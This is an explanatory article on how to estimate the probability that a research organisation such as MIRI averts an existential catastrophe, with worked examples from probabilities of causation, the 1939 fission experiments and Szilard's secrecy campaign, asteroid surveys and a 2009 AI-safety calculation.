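# Estimating the probability that a research organisation averts an existential catastrophe

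## What the probability means and how it is calculated

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. A small number of research organisations exist to make such an event less likely, and their supporters often defend them by estimating that a group has perhaps a one to ten per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Donors use such estimates to decide where to give money, and researchers use them to decide where to work. Much of the published argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The same question applies to any group that tries to prevent an existential catastrophe.

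An estimate of this probability is a degree of belief about two histories, one with the organisation and one without it. Only one of them takes place, so nobody can calculate the probability from historical records alone. People usually estimate it by combining guesses about smaller questions.

The probability also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that a definition limited to extinction leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns. If the definition is instead the loss of a "large fraction" of the future's expected value, she thinks 90% and 50% are both reasonable thresholds, so two people can disagree about an organisation's chances just because they use different thresholds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a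 civilisation-scale catastrophe from the existential outcomes that may follow it. Under that distinction, a group that stops a terrible war has averted an existential catastrophe only if humanity would never have recovered from the war.

### Four kinds of world

We assume that all the factors that could affect the outcome, known or unknown, together determine both what happens if the organisation exists and what would have happened if it had never existed. Each possible state of the world then falls into one of four groups: the catastrophe happens whether or not the organisation exists, humanity is safe whether or not it exists, the organisation averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or it causes one that would not otherwise have happened.

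Epidemiologists sort patients in the same way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. *Sufficient component cause simulations* labels the groups for an exposure and a disease as doomed, immune, preventive and causal.

The averting probability is the probability that the catastrophe would happen without the organisation but does not happen with it. The causing probability is the probability that the catastrophe happens with the organisation but would not have happened without it. The net risk reduction is the averting probability minus the causing probability. It also equals the overall risk without the organisation minus the overall risk with it, because cases where the catastrophe happens either way add the same amount to both risks and cancel out.

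The probability that a research organisation causes an existential catastrophe is plausibly above zero. A safety group might publish a result that helps a careless developer, reassure people who should have stayed worried, or hire someone who would have solved the problem elsewhere.

Now suppose that somebody knows both overall risks exactly: 20% without the organisation and 18% with it. The net risk reduction is 2 percentage points. The averting probability could still be anything from 2% to 20%. Here are three ways of dividing up the worlds, all of which give the same 20% and 18%:

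| Kind of world | Without the organisation | With the organisation | It never causes harm | It causes some harm | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | catastrophe | catastrophe | 18% | 15% | 0% |
| Safe regardless | safe | safe | 80% | 77% | 62% |
| Averted | catastrophe | safe | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Caused | safe | catastrophe | 0% | 3% | 18% |

In the extreme case, the organisation prevents catastrophe in every world where it would otherwise have happened, but causes it in many worlds where it would not have. This is implausible for a real research group, but it is consistent with the two overall risks.

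Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general limits. Write r₀ for the risk without the organisation and r₁ for the risk with it:

max(0, r₀ − r₁) ≤ averting probability ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁)

An organisation averts a catastrophe only if one would have happened without it and none happens with it. The averting probability therefore cannot exceed the probability of either condition, so its upper limit is the smaller of r₀ and 1 − r₁. The averting probability is a "probability of necessity and sufficiency", with the organisation as the cause and safety as the effect. The limits are sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires further assumptions.

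Better data of the same kind would not help much. Tian and Pearl use an invented drug trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. The drug could be killing between 2 and 16 patients per 1,000 who would otherwise have lived, because no patient can be observed both with and without it. People who argue about research organisations have even less evidence, because they have no comparable trial.

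Knowing how the organisation could do harm helps narrow the range for the averting probability. If the organisation could never cause a catastrophe, the averting probability is the difference between the two risks, 2% in the example. Otherwise it is 2% plus the causing probability, so if the causing probability is below 1%, the averting probability is between 2% and 3%. Later work narrows these limits using extra knowledge of roughly this sort. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of what affects what, and *On the Probability of Immunity* (2023) uses a cap on the share of patients who would survive with or without treatment.

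Whether an organisation should exist depends on the net figure, which is the probability that it averts the catastrophe minus the probability that it causes it. A group with a 5% chance of each leaves the overall risk unchanged. An organisation's defenders tend to quote the probability of averting the catastrophe, which is reasonable if the probability of causing it is small, but they then need to argue that it is small.

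### The chain of conditions

Few people try to estimate the two overall risks and subtract. The usual method is to list what has to be true for the organisation to avert the catastrophe and then multiply:

- The danger is real: without deliberate effort, the catastrophe would happen.
- Somebody could prevent it.
- The organisation's work reaches the outcome through some causal channel, such as a technical result that others use, a researcher it trained, or a company decision that it changed.
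- Nobody else would have done the same work in time.

Each probability must be conditional on everything above it in the list. Invented figures of 30%, 50%, 20% and 50% multiply to 1.5%. Organisations claim modest probabilities like this for themselves, and none of the four figures looks outlandish.

Replaceability, or whether someone else would have done the work, is rarely a yes-or-no matter. In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt observes that research one group leaves undone usually gets done later. A group that develops a malaria vaccine then contributes some extra years of benefit. For an existential catastrophe, the dates matter much more. Suppose an organisation would solve the problem in 2040 and the rest of the world would otherwise have solved it in 2045. The organisation averts the catastrophe if the danger arrives in 2042, but makes no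 difference to the outcome if it arrives in 2050.

An organisation may also have several ways to avert the catastrophe, and an estimate that counts only one understates its chances. Adding up the probabilities for each way can overstate them. If a technical result and a trained successor each have a 4% chance of averting the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 8% only if they never both succeed, and 4% if they always succeed together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly warns that multiplying the chances of avoiding each bad outcome does not in general give the chance of avoiding all of them, because the outcomes may overlap or share causes.

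The best-known chain in this area covers only the first condition, that the danger is real. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates how likely it is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gives a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. Assuming the earlier steps hold each time, he gives an 80% chance that there are strong incentives to build such systems, a 40% chance that it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The product of these four estimates is about 13.5%, and further steps remain before humanity permanently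 loses control. The figures date from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimates had shifted and that he now put the overall probability above 10%.

Carlsmith attaches three cautions to the method, all of which apply to chains about organisations. First, people find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have turned out true, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Second, the answer depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90%, and so gives each premise 90%, will give 53% to a conclusion with six premises and 35% to the same conclusion with ten. Third, the conclusion may come true by a route that the premises leave out, which makes the product a lower bound. Carlsmith doesn't think these problems discredit multiplication, because some outcomes do require many conditions, and compressing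 the argument into one or two premises can hide how many.

Careful people who work through the same chain still reach very different estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* ran the figures of Carlsmith's reviewers through a version of his argument and found a median risk of 9.15%. In the distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers, about one expert in ten put the risk above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. These estimates cover only the danger itself and leave out whether a research group could reduce it.

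### Hidden variables

The worst errors come from unknown facts that affect several links in the chain at once. The standard example is the difficulty of the problem. If the problem is hard, the catastrophe is more likely and the organisation is less likely to be able to stop it.

Suppose easy and hard worlds are equally likely. In easy worlds, the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the organisation would avert half of it. In hard worlds, the risk is 80% and the organisation would avert 2% of it. The probability that the organisation averts a catastrophe is then 2.5% in easy worlds (half of 5%) and 1.6% in hard worlds (2% of 80%), which averages to 2.05%.

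An estimator who works link by link could easily multiply the average risk (42.5%) by the average share of that risk that the organisation would avert (26%). The result is about 11%, which is more than five times too high.

The mistake is using 26%, which gives easy and hard worlds equal weight. The calculation should use the organisation's chance of success given that a catastrophe is on its way, and about 94% of the worlds heading for catastrophe are hard. Weighting the two success rates accordingly, the organisation averts about 4.8% of catastrophes, and 4.8% of 42.5% is 2.05% again. Multiplying the probabilities works if each one is conditional on the earlier steps in the chain. People often answer "how likely is this group to succeed?" with an ordinary world in mind, and then apply the answer to one heading for catastrophe.

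Hidden variables can also make a chain of multiplied probabilities come out too low. A group may, for instance, have an unusual theory of why the danger exists. If the theory is right, the danger is large and the group's work is well suited to reducing it; otherwise, both the danger and the work's effect are small. If we swap the two success rates in the earlier example, so that the organisation averts half of the risk in hard worlds and 2% of it in easy ones, the averting probability is about 20%, but the product of the averages is still 11%. This is the error in Carlsmith's first caution.

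*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with two puzzles. A coin flip decides which one goes into a box. One pays $1,000, but the chance of solving it in an hour is below 0.1%. The other pays $1, and almost anyone can solve it. An hour's attempt at the puzzle in the box is worth less than a dollar on average, but multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives $250.

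Evidence that the world is more dangerous can, oddly, lower the averting probability. In the example with easy and hard worlds, learning that the world is hard nearly doubles the risk, from 42.5% to 80%, but lowers the averting probability from 2.05% to 1.6%. An organisation's supporters often begin with evidence that the danger is serious, which in this example slightly weakens their case.

An organisation's own track record is hard to interpret for a related reason. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. The rate of success also depends on the problem's difficulty, which is unknown. A long stretch without success may mean that the approach was bad, or that it was good and the problem is hard. A bad approach is a reason to try another, but a hard problem makes every approach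 less likely to succeed.

### Odds and bits of evidence

Updating a probability on new evidence is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 1% is 1 to 99 and 10% is 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds one should hold after seeing the evidence (the posterior) are the odds one held before it (the prior) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

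Raising a probability from 1% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, because the odds rise from 1:99 to 11:99, which is the same as 1:9. Raising it from one in a million to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 111,000. Such ratios are conveniently measured in bits. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds, and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n. Going from 1% to 10% therefore takes about 3.5 bits, and going from one in a million to 10% takes about 17.

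Whether it is reasonable to give an organisation a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the prior probability. Some writers start very low because they apply a "leverage penalty", which shrinks the prior in proportion to the number of people someone is supposed to be able to affect. A person who starts at one in a million needs 13 more bits of evidence to reach 10% than a person who starts at 1%.

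Seventeen bits may or may not be a lot of evidence. In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu notes that when he tells a stranger his name, the stranger's odds that he is called Mark Xu rise from about one in a million to roughly 20 to 1, an update of about 24 bits from one sentence. A reply, *Weak Evidence is Common*, accepts this example but limits such easy, large updates to cases like names, where the source is mostly honest and the prior is tiny. Its counterexample is overconfidence. If 12% of people are not overconfident, it takes evidence of about 8 to 1 to conclude that a given person is one of them, and asking the person won't provide evidence that strong.

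An organisation's claim that it will avert a catastrophe looks much more like the overconfidence case. Its staff may sincerely believe the claim whether or not it is true, so their word is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. A technical result that outsiders adopt is better evidence, because outsiders are less likely to adopt results from a group whose work leads nowhere.

Even then, the effect of the evidence depends on which link it bears on. In the invented chain of 30%, 50%, 20% and 50%, suppose that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 supports the causal channel and leaves the other three figures unchanged. The channel's probability rises from 20% to 73%, and the averting probability rises from 1.5% to 5.5%. The increase is much less than elevenfold because the evidence does not show that the danger is real or that nobody else would have done the work.

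Bits add up only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Four independent pieces worth one bit each would raise someone's estimate from 1% to about 14%. Four endorsements from people who all read the same essay provide little more evidence than one.

### The field, the organisation and the marginal dollar

"The chance of averting the catastrophe" can refer to everybody who works on the problem, to one organisation, or to one more dollar, and the answers differ enormously. A simple model from *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives a sense of the scale. The problem is all-or-nothing: a partial solution is worth nothing. Nobody knows how much effort a solution takes, only that the amount lies somewhere between x and y, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. If total effort rises from z₀ to z₁, the chance of a solution goes up by

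log(z₁ / z₀) / log(y / x)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the solution costs between $1 million and $10 billion and that the world will spend $100 million before the deadline. The field then has a 50% chance of solving the problem. Without one organisation that accounts for $10 million of the spending, the chance would be 1.1 percentage points lower. Adding one dollar to the $100 million would raise the chance by about one in a billion. The organisation supplies a tenth of the money but accounts for far less than a tenth of the 50%, because each dollar raises the chance by less than the one before.

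Greater uncertainty about the difficulty lowers the marginal figures. If the possible cost spans eight orders of magnitude instead of four, and the planned spending still falls inside the range, the organisation's contribution halves. A single best guess leaves out this uncertainty. Someone who is sure that the solution costs $105 million, and who expects the world to spend $100 million, will conclude that a further $10 million decides the outcome. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", which means expecting not to make the difference while accepting that the small chance of doing so may still justify the effort.

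Cotton-Barratt's essay gives a similar formula, in which the chance of success from one extra unit of resources is a constant divided by the total spent so far. He also notes that both models assume other people's spending stays the same. But a new organisation can attract money to a problem by showing that it is worth working on, or other funders may go elsewhere because they think the problem is already being handled. For a whole organisation, rather than a single dollar, these changes in other people's spending could be the largest part of its effect.

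Probabilities as small as one in a billion raise the problem of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff seems to compel action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. That number can grow much faster than the threat loses credibility. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the victim gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one, an expected gain of nearly 100 days, and the victim hands it over. A one to ten per cent chance that an organisation averts a catastrophe is far too large to raise this problem, as people insure their houses against much smaller risks. A single donor's chance of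 making the difference may still be tiny, however, and the problem can arise without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger is a man in a pub who wants a pint, and he argues from the minute chance that an everyday action changes the future of humanity.

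## Two dangers whose hidden facts were later measured: chain reactions and asteroids

Most estimates of the probability that an organisation averts a catastrophe depend on facts that nobody can check for decades. In two cases, the nuclear chain reaction in 1939 and the search for dangerous asteroids, scientists later measured the fact that mattered most, so we can compare earlier beliefs with what turned out to be true.

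### Fermi's ten per cent

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had spent five years looking for an element that would absorb one neutron and release two. Each new neutron could set off another reaction, and the resulting chain reaction might power an engine or a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep quiet about this possibility.

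Leo Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to raise the possibility of a chain reaction with Enrico Fermi, the leading neutron physicist there. Fermi answered "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi told them there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

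Rabi's reply is about the danger only. In the chain of conditions from the previous section, Fermi's figure belongs to the first link, and it leaves open whether anybody could keep a bomb out of German hands. Suppose Szilard had a one in five chance of doing that if a bomb was possible and the Germans would otherwise have built one. Even if a possible bomb was certain to become a German one, his averting probability on Fermi's figure was 2%. (A German bomb might also have fallen short of an existential catastrophe, but the arithmetic is the same.)

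### What the 1939 experiments measured

The hidden variable was the average number of neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction needs more than one, as *Nuclear fission* (2026) explains, and in practice it needs a margin above that, because some neutrons escape and others end up in nuclei that don't split.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn used it to make a beryllium block give off slow neutrons, and exposed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to them. Neutrons from fission would be fast, so they used a fast-neutron detector. For comparison, they shielded the uranium with a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons and so prevents most of the fission. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, reported about 50 pulses a minute without the shield and 5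 with it. They calculated from the difference that each fission releases "about two" neutrons, which they called a rough estimate.

Fermi's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris found the neutrons too. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) lists the values physicists had by 1940 for the average number of neutrons released per fission: 3.5 (give or take 0.7) from Paris, 2.2 from Herbert Anderson and Fermi, 2.3 from Zinn and Szilard, and 3.05 from Louis Turner at Princeton. The true value is about 2.5.

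Raising Fermi's 10% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 171, or about 7.4 bits of evidence, because the odds rise from 1:9 to 19:1 and 19 × 9 = 171. One afternoon in the laboratory may have provided enough evidence for the narrow claim that fission releases neutrons. Chance alone would almost never turn 5 pulses a minute into 50, so the main worry was a fault in the set-up. Szilard and Zinn tested for one by replacing the uranium with lead. A single experiment provides a ratio of 171 if it is nearly certain to detect real neutrons and has less than a 0.6% chance of producing the same result without them. Three independent experiments need a ratio of only about 5.6 each. But the two at Columbia were not fully independent, because Fermi's neutron source worked badly and he borrowed Szilard's.

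The evidence for a working chain reaction was weaker. For *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (1939), Anderson, Fermi and Szilard put about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide into a tank of manganese solution, which becomes radioactive in proportion to the number of slow neutrons in it. The solution was about 10% more radioactive with the uranium than without it, so the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. They estimated that uranium released about 1.5 neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbed. A chain reaction was therefore possible if something could slow the neutrons down without absorbing many of them.

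They wrote that it was still uncertain whether water could do this. Szilard remembered that they had believed it could until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, told them they were wrong. The outcome then depended on a second hidden variable, the number of neutrons that carbon absorbs. Anderson and Fermi measured that in the spring of 1940 and found that it was very small, and Fermi's team ran the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

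### Was ten per cent too low?

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), part of his wider case against multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs, Yudkowsky argues that known physics gave no reason for a figure as low as Fermi's ten per cent. Physicists already knew enough to expect a chain reaction by default, and ruling one out would have required discovering a new physical fact. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction by January 1939, but nobody would have done so by then even if it was possible, so the lack of a demonstration was weak evidence. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter, and that he would have said one per cent if he had seen Rabi's reply coming.

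Some evidence from the time supports this. Szilard and Zinn's paper gives a reason, independent of their experiment, to expect neutrons from fission. The two fragments of a uranium nucleus have too many neutrons for their size and probably have excess energy, so they might well emit some neutrons, perhaps more than one per fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, used letters, notebooks and memoirs to reconstruct what physicists thought in 1939. By one colleague's account, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, then saw the evidence for it and within minutes suggested that it should release neutrons.

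Other good physicists reacted differently. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, later recalled that he hadn't thought of neutrons being released. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction, he reasoned that uranium deposits could not exist if fission released enough neutrons for one. Szilard's own record was mixed. He had hoped to use beryllium and later indium, neither of which works, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction.

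Yudkowsky partly took back his criticism in May 2013, in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*. He had heard a plausible argument that every route to a bomb depended on uranium-235, the form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Even plutonium, the other bomb material, came from reactors that ran on uranium-235. If the argument is right, nuclear weapons were very nearly impossible, and an estimate of 10% may have been justifiable, though he couldn't see why it should be 10% and not 2% or 50%. Physicists also couldn't count on another element working if uranium failed, because whatever stops one heavy nucleus from releasing neutrons would probably stop the others.

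Part of the disagreement is about what the ten per cent referred to. Releasing neutrons, sustaining a chain reaction and building a bomb are three different outcomes, each harder to achieve than the one before. Fermi's remark, as Szilard remembered it years later, combines the first two, and Yudkowsky's retraction is about the third. Ten per cent looks too low for releasing neutrons. It is much easier to defend for a bomb, since Niels Bohr argued as late as April 1939 that making one would take the entire efforts of a country, which is roughly what it took.

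Hindsight also makes Fermi look worse than he should. Even a calibrated forecaster's ten-per-cent forecasts come true one time in ten. If we had drawn Fermi's forecast at random from everything physicists said that year, the success of the chain reaction would favour a rival who had said 90% by 9 to 1. But people retell this story because the danger was real, and hardly anyone remembers the ten-per-cent forecasts about ideas that came to nothing. If forecasts become famous only when the event happens, the fact that it happened is no evidence about the forecaster's judgement. That leaves the physical arguments available in January 1939, which reasonably support well over ten per cent on neutrons and much less confidence about a weapon.

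### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard acted on his own, higher estimate. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said a cable might follow. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the Paris group assumed the idea had been dropped, and in March it published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

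Szilard's friends kept pressing for secrecy. They won over leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Joliot turned them down in early April, partly because a mistaken press release had made his group think that Americans had already announced the same result. On 22 April his Paris group published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Within days, physicists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same. By Weart's account, the secrecy effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

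A later attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the carbon measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of their department eventually sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed unpublished. German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

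MIRI published a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace. Its summary, *New report* (2015), concludes more cautiously that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard also drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. Grace finds that the letter led to a government committee, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. MIRI had some interest in finding that a far-sighted scientist had made a large difference, so these modest conclusions are more credible.

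So in the best-known example of someone foreseeing such a danger and acting on it, the world would probably have been safe anyway, at least from a German bomb. Secrecy also had drawbacks. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that the lack of a published American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Russians that the United States had a big secret project. Ord (2022) warns against treating this history as a guide, because the development of the bomb might have gone differently a second time. For example, if Fermi had added a line about secrecy to his letter to Joliot, historians might now credit Szilard with much more influence.

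### What an asteroid survey is worth

Asteroids are a simpler case because no human choice affects whether one is on its way. Their current positions and speeds largely determine whether a large one will hit the Earth this century. The probability of an impact describes what astronomers don't know, and they can find out by looking for asteroids and calculating their orbits.

An asteroid about ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, might cause human extinction. Suppose such an impact happens once every hundred million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century. Suppose also that the surveys cost about $100 million, that astronomers would spot any such asteroid in time, that engineers could deflect it, and that nobody would have found it without the surveys. The averting probability is then one in a million. With eight billion people alive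 today, the surveys would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 per life.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill estimated in 2021 that early efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to detect dangerous asteroids had a far lower expected cost, fourteen cents per life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell, by comparison, estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The fourteen-cent figure depends on counting people who haven't been born yet. With the simple inputs above, reaching that figure requires about 700 trillion of them, or ten billion people in each of the next 70,000 centuries.

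Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that sums like this often ignore background risk. People who are saved from one catastrophe may soon die out in another. He works this out for spending on biosecurity, but his method carries over to asteroids. Suppose that L people live in each century and that the total risk of extinction is r per century. Reducing this century's risk by a small amount d then adds

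d × L / r

lives in expectation. Here is what that does to the price, with ten billion people per century in the second and third rows:

| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| Future people too, with a 20% extinction risk per century | 50,000 | $2,000 |
| Future people too, with a 1% extinction risk per century | 1 million | $100 |
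| 700 trillion future people | 700 million | 14 cents |

Thorstad points out that many people who think reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important put the risk this century at 15–20%. If the risk stays that high, they should value asteroid surveys much less than someone who thinks the future is fairly safe. The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. That would make the expected future long again and bring the price back down towards cents. Astronomers can't settle this disagreement, but it affects the price far more than any likely correction to the impact rate would.

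### Value beforehand and effect afterwards

Suppose astronomers complete a survey that can find 90% of the asteroids that could cause extinction, and none of those they find is on course to hit us. Before they started, the averting probability was 0.9 in a million, assuming deflection works. Once they have finished, we know the survey averted nothing, because they found nothing to deflect. Either the Earth was safe all along, or an asteroid they missed is still coming.

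The estimated risk has meanwhile fallen from one in a million to about one in ten million, because astronomers learned from the survey that the danger was smaller than they had feared. This fall of 0.9 in a million equals the averting probability before the survey, but the survey did not remove 90% of the risk. Nobody moved an asteroid, so people are exactly as safe as they would have been without the survey.

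The survey was still worth funding if it looked worth funding beforehand, just as fire insurance isn't a waste in a year without a fire. Similarly, a research organisation with a 5% chance of averting a catastrophe will avert nothing 95% of the time. Learning that it averted nothing is therefore very weak evidence against the 5% estimate, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05 in favour of an estimate of zero. Critics need to show that the estimate was unreasonable given what people knew when they made it.

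### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers in Chile discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, so it could destroy a city but not a civilisation. By late January 2025, NASA estimated a more than 1% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, dropped to 1.5% the next day and was about 0.004% by 24 February.

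The estimated chance of an impact normally rises and then falls like this when an asteroid passes close to the Earth and misses. Astronomers begin with a long line of places where the asteroid might be on the day in question. Suppose the line is 1.27 million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, lies somewhere along it. The chance of an impact is then 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If later observations shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls almost to zero.

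Anyone who trusted the 3.1% should have expected a collapse like this about 97 times in 100. The earlier rise wasn't very surprising either. If an estimate of 1% is well calibrated, it can reach 3.1% in at most about a third of cases, because otherwise more than 1% of such asteroids would hit the Earth. To go from 3.1% to 0.004%, astronomers needed evidence of about 800 to 1 against an impact, or nearly ten bits, and they gathered it in six days. Here too, the probability of a disaster fell by three percentage points without anybody averting one.

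Fermi's estimate of ten per cent changed for the same reason, when physicists measured something that had been true all along. But NASA calculated its 3.1% from observed positions and known measurement errors, whereas nobody knows how Fermi arrived at his number.

### Surveys and deflection tests today

NASA estimates that astronomers have found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of those they have found is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. They have found nearly all of the ten-kilometre ones. Much of the remaining extinction risk from impacts comes from comets that spend most of their time far from the Sun, which we might detect only months or a few years before impact.

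The search for smaller asteroids is far from complete. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. As of 2025, astronomers had found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, should find many more. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA plans to launch in 2027, should also find many, including dark asteroids, which it can detect by their heat.

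Finding a dangerous asteroid helps avert a catastrophe only if someone can also deflect it. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's nearly twelve-hour orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, in October 2024 to measure the asteroid's mass and the damage from the crash.

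DART is good evidence that we could deflect an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4, given enough warning. It is much weaker evidence that we could deflect one large enough to cause extinction. A ten-kilometre asteroid as dense as Dimorphos would have roughly 240,000 times its mass, so the same crash would change its speed by roughly 1/240,000 as much. The one-in-a-million figure assumed that deflection always works. If it worked only half the time, the averting probability would halve and every price in the table would double.

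## The Singularity Institute calculation of 2009

The asteroid surveys had about a one in a million chance of averting an existential catastrophe. In an October 2009 talk, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), estimated the corresponding chance for work on AI safety at about 7%, some 70,000 times higher. She got this figure by multiplying four guesses, because she had no measurements comparable to those astronomers can make of orbits.

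### What the talk was for

Salamon's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit was titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation", according to the programme in Orban (2009), *Singularity Summit 2009*. The institute founded the Summit, a conference on future technology, in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page.

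Most of the talk was about how people make decisions. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine whose reporter blogged from the hall, the speaker complained that people act out of habit or to fill a role. For example, they spend four years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without first comparing salaries. She recommended writing down rough estimates, even poor ones, and using them to set goals.

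The calculation about AI was meant to show how much can depend on such an estimate. Economists call this the value of information, which is the amount by which a fact improves the choice it informs. Suppose a donor with $1,000 knows that one of two projects saves eight lives per dollar and the other saves none, but not which is which. A blind choice saves 4,000 lives on average. If half a day's reading would identify the right project, doing it would save another 4,000 on average.

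Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it involved many simplifications and estimated figures. One of her principles was "Estimates in, estimates out." She said that anyone who thought the stakes might be high should recalculate more carefully. But she added that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust".

### The four guesses

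The author of *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reused her figures:

- Humanity builds advanced AI before something else kills it off: 80%.
- AI without safeguards kills us: 80%.
- We manage to build safeguards: 40%.
- Current work is the reason we manage: 30%.

The product is 7.68%, which the talk gave as 7%.

The guesses also imply an overall risk with and without the current work. There is a 64% chance that somebody builds AI that would kill us without safeguards, and a 60% chance that we then fail to build them, so the risk is about 38%. Without the current work, 30% of the successes would disappear, so the chance of building safeguards would fall from 40% to 28% and the risk would be about 46%. The difference is 7.68 percentage points. Salamon's 7% is therefore a net risk reduction, and it is also the probability that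 current work averts a catastrophe if such work could never cause one.

People misread the figure almost at once. The reporter for The New Atlantis guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. The LessWrong author thought it was the chance that the Singularity Institute's own work would save the world, but the last step of Salamon's calculation covered all current work on the problem.

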